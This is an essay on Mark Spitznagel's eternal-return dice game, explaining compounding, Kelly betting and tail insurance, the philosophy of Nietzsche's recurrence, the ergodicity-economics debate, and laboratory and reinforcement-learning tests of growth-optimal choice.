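# Zarathustra's die: Mark Spitznagel's eternal-return dice game, compound growth and the avoidance of ruin

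## The demon and the dice game

Zarathustra's die is a thought experiment about investing, named after the prophet who teaches eternal recurrence in Friedrich Nietzsche's work. A player bets everything on one roll of a six-sided die, bets whatever remains on the next roll, and continues for hundreds of rolls. Each roll earns 3.3% on average, yet the typical player finishes 300 rolls with about a hundredth of the original stake. This happens because of compounding, in which each result multiplies the wealth left by the one before.

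The game comes from Mark Spitznagel, a former trader in the Chicago bond pit who started the hedge fund Universa Investments in 2007. In his 2021 book *Safe Haven*, he argues that protection against large losses can make an investor richer in the long run, whereas most people think of it as an expense they accept for peace of mind.

The book's third chapter, "The Eternal Return", begins with Nietzsche's life. He held the chair of classical philology at Basel, and the opening in O'Reilly's *The Eternal Return* emphasizes that the Bernoullis, the family of mathematicians from the previous chapter, had worked at the same university. Spitznagel then turns to section 341 of *The Gay Science* (1882), in which a demon steals up on you in your loneliest hour. It tells you that you will live your life again innumerable times, with nothing new in it and every pain and joy in the same order, down to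 the spider and the moonlight between the trees. Nietzsche asks whether you would curse the demon or call him a god, and adds that the question "do you want this again?" would then weigh on everything you do.

Spitznagel applies that question to portfolios. *Safe Haven Investing by Mark Spitznagel* (2022), one reader's detailed notes on the book, summarizes his version as whether you would still make the same investments if your investment return were an eternal return. Nietzsche's demon speaks about a life as you have lived it, but an investor has to choose before the dice fall. *Amor fati* (antinous and lucilius, 2021) retells a variant of Spitznagel's that addresses this difference. In it, you are about to enter a five-year loop that will repeat for ever, and you must settle on a strategy now, without knowing what those five years hold.

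Spitznagel contrasts the demon with a kind of multiverse, in which an investor lives a great many alternative lives and collects the average of them all. A casino is roughly in that position because it plays thousands of small games side by side, but Spitznagel reminds readers that they are not casinos. Pearson (2020), in *Nietzsche and Ergodicity*, had already connected Nietzsche's thought with ergodicity, the property of a quantity whose average over time for one player equals its average across many players. The dice game shows how far apart those two averages can be.

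### The game, roll by roll

A roll of 1 costs the player half of their wealth. A 2, 3, 4 or 5 adds 5%, and a 6 adds 50%. The expected value of a bet is the arithmetic average of all its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here every face has the same probability, so

$$\frac{-50 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 50}{6} = +3.3\%.$$

The geometric average return is the constant return per round that would give the same final wealth as the varying returns did. Take six rolls in which each face comes up once. Their order makes no difference, since multiplication does not care about order:

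$$0.5 \times 1.05^4 \times 1.5 = 0.912, \qquad 0.912^{1/6} = 0.985.$$

That is a loss of about 1.5% per roll. The whole gap comes from the 1 and the 6, whose returns add up to zero but compound to a 25% loss. A stake of 100 falls to 50 and then rises to 75, or rises to 150 and then falls to 75. Four gains of 5% lift the 75 only to 91. Undoing a halving takes a doubling, and the best roll gains only 50%. Spitznagel calls this drag the "volatility tax".

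Over 300 rolls the two averages diverge widely. The mean final wealth across all possible players is 1.0333 to the power 300, or about 18,700 times the stake. The median, which half of all players exceed, is close to what a player gets from fifty rolls of each face, which is 0.912 to the power 50, or about 0.01 times the stake. If everyone starts with 10,000, the mean is about 187 million and the median is about 100.

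Both figures are correct, because a very small number of very rich players raise the mean. The logarithm of final wealth is the sum of the logarithms of 300 results, and over that many results it is closely approximated by a normal distribution with a mean of −4.63 and a standard deviation of 5.71. Breaking even requires landing 0.81 standard deviations above the centre. About 21% of players do at least that well, and some finish enormously ahead. Only about one player in 200 ends with more than the mean final wealth, and the unluckiest 5% keep less than a millionth of their starting wealth.

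In Spitznagel's argument, "one path" means one sequence of many rolls, not one roll. On this arithmetic, someone who will play exactly once and never risk the proceeds again has little reason to decline, since five of the six faces make a profit, the expected return is +3.3% and the median return is +5%. The problem arises when the player bets the same money again.

*Safe Haven Investing by Mark Spitznagel* includes the reader's own suggestion to act like a small casino by running several entirely separate portfolios. This works very well in the dice game. If the stake is split among a hundred pots, each with its own die, the best pot will typically end thousands of times larger than it started, enough to make up for poor results in the other ninety-nine. This works because the dice are independent. Portfolios that all fall in the same crash are not independent, even if they are held in separate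 accounts.

### Holding back, and buying cover

Spitznagel's simpler remedy is to bet less. The player stakes 40% of current wealth on each roll, keeps the rest in cash that earns nothing, and restores the 40/60 split before the next roll. Starting from 100, a roll of 1 now leaves 80, a 2, 3, 4 or 5 leaves 102, and a 6 leaves 120. The expected return per roll falls from 3.3% to 1.3%, but the geometric average return rises from −1.5% to +0.64%, and the median player ends 300 rolls with 6.8 times their starting wealth.

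The 40% comes from the Kelly criterion, the rule of staking whatever fraction gives the fastest long-run growth. (The exact optimum for this die is nearer 38%, but growth is almost the same at 40%.) Growth stays positive up to a stake of about 73% and is negative above that. A player who worries more about bad luck than about the median can stake less. According to *Safe Haven Investing by Mark Spitznagel*, the book also chooses a bet size for the fifth percentile, the path that only one player in twenty falls below, and arrives at a stake of about 10%. By the normal approximation, the fifth-percentile player ends with less than a quarter of their money when staking 40%. When staking 10%, they end about 5% up, but the median falls to 2.4 times the starting money.

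The cleverer remedy is insurance. The player puts 91% of wealth into the game and 9% into a side bet that pays only on a 1. On a 1 the side bet earns a profit of 500%, so a premium of 9 comes back as 54. On any other face the premium is gone. Starting from 100:

- a 1 leaves 45.5 + 54 = 99.5;
- a 2, 3, 4 or 5 leaves 95.55;
- a 6 leaves 136.5.

The insured player loses money on five of the six faces, whereas the uninsured player gains on five. The insured player's geometric average return is still +2.1%, with an expected value of +3.0%. After 300 rolls, the median insured player has about 490 times the stake, and one at the fifth percentile has roughly twelve times. Insurance lowers the expected value by only 0.3 percentage points and raises the geometric average return by 3.6.

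The gains from insurance in these figures depend on its price. Spitznagel's imaginary insurer returns six times the premium on one face in six, so the bet has an expected value of exactly zero and leaves the insurer no margin for costs, capital or profit. If the insurer instead returned a total of five times the premium, the same 91/9 split would yield growth of only about +0.5% per roll, which is worse than hedging with plain cash. Even the best split at that price, with about 7.4% spent on cover, yields only +0.56%.

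| Strategy | From 100, after a 1 / a 2–5 / a 6 | Expected value per roll | Geometric average return | Median after 300 rolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the game | 50 / 105 / 150 | +3.3% | −1.5% | 0.01 × stake |
| 40% game, 60% cash | 80 / 102 / 120 | +1.3% | +0.64% | 6.8 × stake |
| 91% game, 9% cover returning 6 × premium | 99.5 / 95.6 / 136.5 | +3.0% | +2.1% | 490 × stake |
| 91% game, 9% cover returning 5 × premium | 90.5 / 95.6 / 136.5 | +1.5% | +0.5% | 4.3 × stake |

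Insurance stops helping if it pays out only three times the premium, which makes it twice the fair price. Suppose a player starts with 100 and moves 1% of it from the game into cover on those terms. A roll of 1 now leaves 49.5 from the game and 3 from the cover. The total of 52.5 is 5% more than the 50 an uninsured player would have. After any of the other five faces, the insured player is 1% poorer than the uninsured one. Five losses of 1% more than cancel one gain of 5%, and any larger purchase does worse. Buying too much cover also hurts growth at the original, fair price. With 20% of wealth in cover, growth falls to about −0.75% per roll, which is presumably why Spitznagel recommends insurance only in small amounts.

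How much overpricing a buyer can tolerate depends on the size of the loss. The 7 Circles' *Tail Risk Protection* describes a game that Mike Lawler, a former mathematics professor, made up after reading the book. Four outcomes are mild, but in one year in a hundred the player loses 80% of their wealth. Cover costs 1.6% a year, double the average insured loss of 0.8%, yet it raises growth from 4.25% to 4.35%. These growth rates are geometric averages, though the page presents them as expected returns. The expected return falls from 5.25% to about 4.5%. After an 80% loss, wealth must grow to five times what remains to recover, so a buyer can overpay for cover and still have faster compound growth.

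Universa modelled market insurance with a similar payoff. It loses its whole cost in an ordinary year and makes ten times its cost in a year when the S&P 500 share index falls by 15% or more. The dice game can't show whether anyone can buy such insurance at a good enough price, which has to be checked against market records.

### What the demon adds

The arithmetic so far does not depend on Nietzsche's eternal recurrence, because wealth compounds within a single life of 300 rolls. Eternal recurrence is the thought that one's life will return identically, without end. In *The Eternal Return*, D'Iorio (2014) insists that all of Nietzsche's texts on the subject mean this, against the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who had claimed that only what is joyful and affirmative returns. On D'Iorio's reading, a player who turned 100 into 1 starts the next life from 100 again, rolls the same 300 numbers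 and ends at 1.

Repetition also does not change which strategy ranks first. If every path repeats a thousand times, each is worth a thousand times as much, so a player who ranked strategies by expected value before the demon's visit has the same ranking after it. Philosophers have debated a similar point. Sinhababu, in *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence*, quotes Ivan Soll's view that endless repetition should leave us indifferent, and Paul Katsafanas's remark that multiplying a life leaves the ratio of suffering to whatever redeems it unchanged. Sinhababu replies that the total still matters because it determines how strongly to prefer existence, even where it does not determine whether to prefer it. That seems a fair defence of Nietzsche, but it does not help an investor choose between bets.

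The demon can make an average feel like the wrong kind of answer, because nobody lives the mean of 18,700 times the stake. A person asked to accept one path for ever starts to think about the paths they are likely to get, including the bad ones, and may easily come to prefer the insured game. But the demon's question does not require that preference, and the prudence is Spitznagel's own. A gambler might say, without contradicting anything in *The Gay Science*, that a one-in-five chance of finishing ahead is worth a four-in-five chance of finishing behind. Nietzsche allows that a single tremendous moment could make someone bless the whole cycle. On D'Iorio's reading, recurrence belongs to a philosophy strong enough to accept existence with its worst parts included, which is quite different from recommending a hedge.

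Whether the cosmos really repeats hardly matters here. Spitznagel heads the chapter's opening "An Existential Imperative", which is close to the title of *Nietzsche's Existential Imperative* (Indiana University Press), a book that treats the truth of the doctrine as of little consequence. Sinhababu says most recent scholars also take recurrence as a way to examine values, but thinks they understate the importance of the physics. The best evidence for this view is a note in which Nietzsche himself uses dice.

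Nietzsche wrote the note in the spring of 1888 but never published it. Later editors printed it as section 1066 of *The Will to Power*, and Shores (2009) reproduces it in Walter Kaufmann and R. J. Hollingdale's translation. Nietzsche reasons that if the world has a definite quantity of force and a definite number of centres of force, it can pass through only a calculable number of combinations in "the great dice game of existence". In infinite time, every combination must come up infinitely often. Since each combination conditions the ones that follow, the world runs in a circle of identical series.

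Sinhababu points out that the last step needs determinism. Without it, states still recur, but in irregular order, much as in the recurrence theorem that Henri Poincaré proved at almost the same time. Shores reads the rolls as pure chance and finds the repetition in ever longer stretches of the sequence. This reading is ingenious but hard to reconcile with Nietzsche's talk of a circular movement.

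On either reading, Nietzsche's dice game differs from Spitznagel's. Every combination eventually turns up in it, the lucky paths along with the unlucky ones, so it is closer to the multiverse of alternative lives than to the demon's single path. It also excludes ruin, a state from which play cannot resume. Nietzsche argues in the same note that if the world could reach a final state, it would have done so already. Poincaré's theorem likewise covers only systems in which whatever was once possible stays possible, so it does not apply to an investor who can go bankrupt.

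Strictly speaking, Spitznagel's player never goes bankrupt, because a roll of 1 takes only half of the player's wealth and the game can always continue. If a 1 took everything, the expected loss would be only 5% per roll, but more than half of players would be out of the game after four rolls.

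## What the mathematics proves and where it is disputed

In 1738, the Basel mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people judge a gamble by how useful its outcomes are to them. He took the usefulness of an extra coin to be inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, and adding up those shrinking increments gives a logarithm. On this scale, called logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, and zero wealth counts as minus infinity, so losing everything is infinitely bad.

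The geometric average return is the exponential of the average logarithm. For one roll of Spitznagel's die with everything staked, the average logarithm is −0.0154, and $e^{-0.0154}$ is 0.985, a loss of 1.5% per roll. Someone with logarithmic utility would therefore refuse to stake everything, even on a single roll.

Bernoulli tried his rule on a merchant, and Spitznagel takes over the example. The merchant has 3,000 in other wealth and a cargo that will sell for 10,000 if it arrives. There is a 5% chance that pirates take it, and insurance costs 800. The average loss is only 500, so by expected value the premium is 300 too high. But the geometric average of the merchant's wealth without insurance is

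$$13{,}000^{0.95} \times 3{,}000^{0.05} \approx 12{,}081,$$

while an insured merchant has 12,200 whatever happens. The insurer expects to gain 300, and the merchant's geometric average rises by 119. Any premium between 500 and about 919 suits them both.

With more than about 5,043 in other wealth, the same merchant would have a higher geometric average without the insurance. An insurer who wrote only this policy and also judged by logarithms would need wealth of about 14,243 to accept the risk for 800. The trade works because the same loss would hurt the merchant far more than the insurer.

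### Deriving the Kelly stake

John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, asked in 1956 how much to bet when a favourable bet comes round again and again. Take a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ and doubles the stake on heads. A player who always bets the fraction $f$ multiplies their wealth by $1+f$ on a win and by $1-f$ on a loss, so the average logarithm per toss is

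$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

In a double-or-nothing game with favorable odds, expected logarithmic growth is greatest when the player bets a fraction $f = 2p-1$ of their wealth, where $p$ is the probability of winning. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* attributes this rule to Kelly. With a 55% chance of winning, the player bets 10% of their wealth.

The die has three different results, but the method is the same. The average logarithm is

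$$g(f) = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[\ln(1-0.5f) + 4\ln(1+0.05f) + \ln(1+0.5f)\right].$$

Setting its slope to zero and clearing the fractions leaves $3f^2 + 20f - 8 = 0$, whose positive root is 0.3785. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so its maximum is at this root, and the best stake is about 38% of current wealth.

Gamblers who know the Kelly formula often bet half of what it recommends. On the die, half the Kelly stake keeps about 74% of the growth and cuts the chance of being behind after 300 rolls from 16% to 7%. A player who misjudges the odds also does less harm by betting half the Kelly stake than by betting double, which makes growth slightly negative.

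Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an edge of 14%. Each run started with 1,000, and the median result over 1,000 runs was 17,269 with the full Kelly stake and 8,043 with half. But the full stake failed to make a profit in 130 runs, compared with 46 for the half stake, and its worst run ended with 18.

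Some players also have to stop if their wealth falls to a certain threshold, for example because a lender forces them to sell. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* that, in a continuous-time model, the best fixed stake is then strictly below Kelly's, as long as the threshold is within reach and hitting it is costly. The result can reverse when wealth moves in jumps, as it does with dice. If a bad roll can carry the player well below the threshold, and the player still receives nearly the threshold amount, the best stake can exceed Kelly's because somebody else bears the excess loss.

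### How long is the long run?

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent results settles on its expected value with probability one. In a compounding game, this applies to the average logarithm of the return per roll, which is the growth rate. So, with probability one, a Kelly player eventually overtakes a rival who always stakes a different fixed fraction, and then stays ahead forever.

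The theorem does not give the number of rolls this takes. After eight rolls with everything staked, 53% of players are still ahead of where they started. The share falls to about 21% after 300 rolls, 7% after 1,000 and 0.5% after 3,000. Players' growth rates converge, but their fortunes keep drifting apart, because the standard deviation of the logarithm of wealth grows with the square root of the number of rolls. After 300 rolls, a difference of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a player's wealth by about 300.

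Two sensible stakes take the longest to tell apart. If a Kelly player and a half-Kelly player bet on the same die, the Kelly player is ahead only about 69% of the time after 300 rolls, and reaching 95% takes about 3,250 rolls. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reaches a similar conclusion about business ventures and undiversified speculative shares. For these, the long run "can be quite long", although a moderate number of plays may be enough when the risk is low.

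### Growth in place of taste

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, thinks Bernoulli had the right formula but the wrong reason for it. In his alternative, which he calls ergodicity economics, Peters judges a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time, and he needs no assumption about how much anyone enjoys money.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, begin by asking how a gamble repeats. Suppose the die paid fixed sums regardless of the player's wealth: a 1 cost 50, a 2, 3, 4 or 5 paid 5, and a 6 paid 50. The average gain over 300 rolls would be 1,000, and about 98% of players would finish ahead if they could go into debt along the way. The change in wealth per roll would be ergodic. If the same numbers are percentages of current wealth, only 21% finish ahead. The change in wealth is then non-ergodic, but the change in its logarithm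 is ergodic, so the expected change in the logarithm describes what happens to a single player in the long run.

The general method is to find a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic and then maximise its expected rate of change. For fixed sums the function is wealth itself, and for compounding bets it is the logarithm of wealth. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) extends the method to other kinds of growth and points out that the function plays the same role in the equations as a utility function. Someone who accepts the fixed-sum die and rejects the compounding one looks brave in one game and timid in the other, although their goal is the same. "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are," Peters writes. The threshold result of Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, since an observer who overlooked the threshold would attribute a sensible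 small stake to a nervous temperament.

Bernoulli was less attached to the logarithm and also accepted a square root, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer had suggested. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters treats this as evidence that Bernoulli did not have growth over time in mind, because the square root can't be interpreted that way when bets compound. The choice of function greatly affects the stake in the dice game. A player with square-root utility stakes 72%, just short of the 73% at which growth stops. Peters would consider that stake a mistake, but many economists would treat it as a matter of preference.

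### Samuelson's player

Paul Samuelson, one of the most influential economists of the twentieth century, defended the right to such tastes for decades. His target in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), a reprint of a paper from 1971, is the belief that maximising the geometric average at every step will, over a long sequence, come close to maximising anyone's expected utility. Four players with different utility functions, each choosing the best fixed stake on the die, show how far apart the answers can be:

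| Utility of wealth $w$ | Best stake | Mean after 300 rolls | Median after 300 rolls | Chance of ending behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ (risk-neutral) | 100% | 18,700 × start | 0.01 × start | 79% |
| $\sqrt{w}$ | 72% | 1,240 × start | 1.1 × start | 49% |
| $\ln w$ | 38% | 43 × start | 6.9 × start | 16% |
| $-1/w$ | 19% | 6.8 × start | 4.3 × start | 7% |

These stakes are the same whether the game has 300 rolls or 3 million. The square-root player knows that the logarithmic player will probably be richer, about 82% of the time after 300 rolls and almost always after enough of them. But the square-root player values the 72% stake as much as a guaranteed 42 times the starting money, and the Kelly stake as much as only 17 times, because the larger stake wins enormously on rare paths.

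Samuelson never denied the result about probabilities. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), he wrote that the logarithmic player will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". But he didn't think this should override his own tastes for risk.

Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He defends Kelly betting mostly on practical grounds, noting that successful gamblers and fund managers have used it, often with reduced stakes. He also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that the faster-growing portfolio does better in the long run, but added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should not necessarily hold it. That concession seems right, because a player who understands the odds and still wants a small chance of a very large win has made no mathematical error.

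The disagreement extends to cautious players. According to Ziemba, Samuelson thought that half Kelly, or the utility function $-1/w$, described real investors better than the logarithm did. In the table, a player with this utility function stakes 19%, almost exactly half of Kelly's 38%, and would find the growth-maximising stake too risky.

### Parallel universes and half a cent

Peters objects more broadly to expected utility theory, the standard approach in which people maximise the probability-weighted average of their utility. He argues that it implicitly assumes ergodicity. In his view, averaging over all possible outcomes makes sense only if people can share resources with copies of themselves in parallel universes, much like the multiverse of investors that Spitznagel contrasts with the demon.

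Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory needs neither ergodicity nor parallel universes. Expected utility is a number for ranking choices, and it need not be a payoff that anyone receives. It applies to one person making one decision, and its best-known justifications do not mention averages over time or over people. The economists have much the better case on this point. Peters shows that expected *wealth* can badly mislead an individual, but a player with logarithmic utility refuses to stake everything on the die, and this requires no assumption about time.

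Doctor and colleagues also offer a counterexample to choosing by growth. You have $10,000 and must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 every round, so you are certain to end with less than half a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by $10^{-200{,}000}$, which is effectively zero. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves you with $10 million.

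A has the higher growth rate, although nearly everyone would choose B. Measured in powers of ten, A changes wealth by −3 per round, while B changes it by an average of $0.9999 \times 1 - 0.0001 \times 200{,}000$, or about −19.

A defender of growth rates can reasonably reply that three rounds are far too few for the average to mean anything. The disaster in B happens about once in 10,000 rounds, and over several times that many rounds A almost certainly shrinks wealth less than B does, although both leave you with nothing. The growth rate alone, however, cannot settle how many rounds are enough. Bernoulli's logarithm also gives the wrong answer here, but an expected-utility theorist can choose another function, one that treats all amounts below a cent as equally bad. Peters has less freedom to do that, because in his theory the way wealth compounds determines the function.

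### Foundations and tests

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with "a new metaphysical justification". They think any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology, so they find Peters's attempt to leave it out unpersuasive. They also say that ergodicity economists who criticise utility theories misunderstand how those theories work.

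Peters was one of eleven authors who replied in the same journal. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) say that Ford and Kay wrongly describe the theory as working only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They say that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and that its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory in laboratory experiments. Ford and Kay responded in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that the eleven had misread them and that their criticism still stood.

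Hulme and colleagues are right that 300 rolls of the die leave plenty of uncertainty, since some players end up rich and others with almost nothing. But that uncertainty makes it harder to leave psychology out of the choice of stake, because if one stake has the better median and another the better upper tail, a player needs some way of weighing them. The growth rate is one of many possible ways.

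A blunter attack came from the economist Alexis Akira Toda. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, charges that the theory has produced few testable implications, and he compares it with a list of warning signs from Wikipedia. He does give one testable implication himself. Suppose a risky asset has expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, and a safe asset returns $r$. An investor who maximises growth puts the fraction

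$$\theta = \frac{\mu - r}{\sigma^2}$$

of their wealth in the risky asset. The standard solution, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, divides this by a personal coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$. The two agree when $\gamma = 1$, the case of logarithmic utility.

This example rather undermines the word "pseudoscience". If shares beat cash by 5 percentage points a year with a volatility of 16%, every growth-maximising investor should hold 195% of their wealth in shares, borrowing nearly as much as they own. An investor with $\gamma = 3$ should hold 65%. The growth rule has no adjustable coefficient like $\gamma$, so in this problem it is easier to refute than the theory Toda prefers.

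His other example is a stronger objection. A person earns money when young and in middle age, spends some of it, invests the rest and then retires. Economists can work out how much the person should spend at each stage once they have assumed a utility function, but maximising the growth of wealth gives no obvious answer, since spending always reduces wealth. Doctor and colleagues make the same point about parents who want to spend more while they are raising children. Peters and Gell-Mann promised a later extension to more general kinds of growth, but a wider choice of growth processes would not by itself explain what people want the money for.

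### One roll with nothing after it

None of these critics disputes the theorem about compounding. If a player makes many independent bets on the same terms and always stakes the same fraction, the Kelly stake gives the highest long-run growth rate and, over enough rolls, practically the highest median wealth. The critics dispute the further claim that a rational person must therefore choose the Kelly stake. That claim can enter a derivation as an assumption. For example, Wheeler (2025), in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*, derives the logarithm as the only suitable transformation for combining successive bets, but he assumes that the combination must preserve the time-average growth rate. Samuelson's square-root player would reject that assumption.

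The theorem does not apply to a single roll that is never repeated, because there is no series of results whose average could settle. In that case, the two justifications for the logarithm lead to different conclusions. Bernoulli's player still refuses to stake everything, because halving their wealth hurts more than the likely gains please them. A player who cares only about long-run growth has no such reason to refuse.

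Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that their methods give little insight into one-shot gambles, such as a coin toss after which the player dies. They regard such cases as very unusual, since a person who loses their house cannot bet it again. That is a good reason to look beyond the next roll, but a gamble can have lasting consequences without being repeated. If someone rolls once, banks the result and lives on a salary, the roll still affects their future, but the formula for 300 identical rolls does not apply.

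It is also not always obvious what counts as one gamble. Two rolls of the die amount to a single bet with a 1 in 36 chance of losing 75%, an 8 in 36 chance of losing 47.5%, a 2 in 36 chance of losing 25%, and a 25 in 36 chance of a profit. A player who cares only about their wealth at the end should value the bet the same under either description. Expected utility theory guarantees this because it values a bet only by its final outcomes and their probabilities. A theory with separate rules for single and repeated gambles first needs a way to decide whether the two rolls are one gamble or two.

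## Tests on people, learning programs and markets

Peters's theory predicts that the same person will be bolder when gambles add or subtract fixed sums than when they multiply wealth. Experimenters can test this against the usual economic model, in which each person has the same attitude to risk in both settings.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen, who gambled inside a brain scanner on two days. Each day they received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and saw a new set of nine abstract images. On one day, each image added or took away a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. Nobody told the participants that the days differed. They learned what the images did by watching their wealth change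 more than 300 times, then made 312 choices between gambles. Each gamble was a coin toss between two images, and participants did not see the outcomes as they played. At the end of the day, ten of their chosen gambles, picked at random, counted for real money.

The researchers fitted a number, η, to each person's choices. An η of 0 means the person goes by expected value, and an η of 1 means they have logarithmic utility. Samuelson's square-root player would score 0.5. Peters's theory predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day, and the most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15. As predicted, η was higher on the multiplicative day for all 18 people, by an average of 1.001.

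The raw choices are less clear-cut. In 25 of each day's 312 choices, a player with linear utility and a player with logarithmic utility would pick different gambles. Participants picked the logarithmic player's gamble 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% on the additive day. Multiplying wealth clearly made them more cautious, but in these choices they did not favour the gamble with the higher expected value when the sums were fixed.

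Critics objected that participants had to guess their current wealth, and that the limits on wealth during the learning phase affected the two days differently. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems in a preregistered replication with 58 people. Participants could always see their wealth on the screen, it changed immediately after each of the 160 choices per session, and the final payment was proportional to it. All 58 were more cautious under multiplication, with group estimates of 0.10 and 1.06. This is strong evidence that the effect is real in the laboratory, though it comes from people close to the theory. Peters co-wrote the replication, and Oliver Hulme worked on both experiments.

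Results were more mixed in a third study, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), in which people stated their choices in several gambles. According to Skjold and colleagues, participants became more cautious under multiplication only when they had to decide quickly.

### Growth-seeking or ordinary caution?

The two Copenhagen experiments count against the idea that people have one fixed η and judge every gamble by the wealth on the screen. They do not rule out expected-utility maximisers who look ahead. In the fixed-sum version of Spitznagel's die, the worst roll costs 50. A player with logarithmic utility and only 100 should refuse to roll, but should accept if other winnings will bring their wealth to about 1,100, because 50 is then a small share of it. Greater wealth does not make percentage bets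 more acceptable to this player, since losing half lowers logarithmic utility by the same amount at 100 and at 1,100.

A person with unchanging logarithmic utility for the final payout can take more risk when gambles add to wealth than when they multiply it. This resembles the observed shift, especially in the replication, where every choice counted towards the payout. The experiments therefore distinguish growth-seeking from a fixed caution that judges each gamble separately, but not from Bernoulli's logarithmic utility applied to the final payout.

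In the replication, people who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, even though the rules had changed (the correlation was 0.44). Skjold and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Haghani and Dewey in which players chose how much to stake on a favourable coin. The average stake was about 15%, not far from the Kelly stake of 20%, but it varied widely between players and from round to round.

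Participants in the Copenhagen experiments could not lose their own savings, and Meder and colleagues make no claim about decisions with real wealth outside the laboratory. Even if people did choose this way with their savings, that would not show that everyone ought to do so.

### Programs that learn by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it numerical rewards and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual goal is to maximise the expected total reward, which causes problems when gambles compound.

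*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coin game. The program starts with 100 and decides what fraction to stake on each toss. Heads earns 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. Staking everything has an expected return of +5% per toss but a geometric average return of about −5%. The Kelly stake is 25% of wealth, which gives growth of about 0.6% per toss. Any fixed stake above 50% shrinks wealth in the long run.

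A program trained on this game with proximal policy optimization, a widely used method, found neither the stake with the highest expected value, which is 100%, nor one that makes wealth grow. It lost money, though more slowly than a player who stakes everything.

One correction rewards the program for changes in a transformed version of its wealth. The program estimates the transformation from data, so nobody has to specify a logarithm. With this correction, the program learned a winning strategy, but it needs a record of returns before it can estimate the transformation.

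Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, instead blend an estimate of the geometric average into the program's target. This method also produced a winning strategy in the coin game. They mainly tested it on two standard control problems, landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart, and it raised the median reward in both for most of the blends they tried. Those results are less relevant to the dice game. Sheng and Baumann describe the pole problem's rewards as relatively ergodic, so the improvement there may have little to do with compounding.

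A third correction leaves the rewards unchanged but has the program make the same choice many times within each training episode. It also outperformed standard training. Over long episodes, enormous wins become so rare that the average of the sampled paths moves close to the typical result. If the player stakes everything for 1,000 tosses, only about one path in a trillion ends above the mean. The program learns caution because its sample contains none of those paths, although staking everything still has the highest true expected value.

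These studies show that a program can learn to bet sensibly without being given the odds, and that a standard method can fail at a very simple compounding game. The researchers chose growth as the goal, so the studies can't show that it is the right one. Baumann and colleagues note that all three corrections have so far worked only in fairly simple environments.

Their other example, a delivery robot, involves ruin instead of compounding. A direct route earns 90 points per trip but carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route earns 80. The direct route has the higher average for one trip, about 89 points, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed. With about 23 or more trips ahead, the safe route has the higher expected total. Expected value therefore gives the right answer here, without a logarithm, when it is calculated over the robot's whole working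 life instead of a single trip.

### A die with 120 faces

In *Safe Haven*, Spitznagel replaces invented odds with market history, using a 120-sided die. Each face carries the S&P 500's return in one calendar year, and repeated rolls produce many possible investment histories. He then adds possible safe havens to the shares and checks whether compound growth rises. According to *Safe Haven Investing by Mark Spitznagel*, three-month Treasury bills and a commodity trading strategy lowered growth, and 20-year Treasury bonds were borderline. Insurance against crashes, which Spitznagel sells, raised growth. The other candidate that raised growth was gold, largely because of the 1970s.

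The die can show whether a given payoff would have combined well with American shares. It cannot produce a year worse than the worst one on its faces, and independent rolls break up slumps that lasted several years. The insurance has no comparable price history, and Spitznagel assumes its payoff.

Spitznagel's *Not All Risk Mitigation Is Created Equal* (2017) sets out the assumption in a simpler test on the 20 years to 2016. Universa models the insurance as all-or-nothing, with a profit of 900% in a year when the index loses 15% or more. A portfolio with 97% in shares and 3% in insurance, rebalanced every year, grew 0.67 percentage points a year faster than shares alone. A 10% holding in an imaginary fund that earned 20% in crashes and at least 5% in other years added only 0.18 points.

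Summaries of Spitznagel's work give different allocations because he has used several. The published test uses 3%, and Universa's letters to clients have used 3.33% and 2%. One reader's summary of Spitznagel's book gives 0.5% for the test with 120 years of returns. An allocation that small needs a much larger payoff, since 0.5% earning 900% would add only 4.5 percentage points in a crash year.

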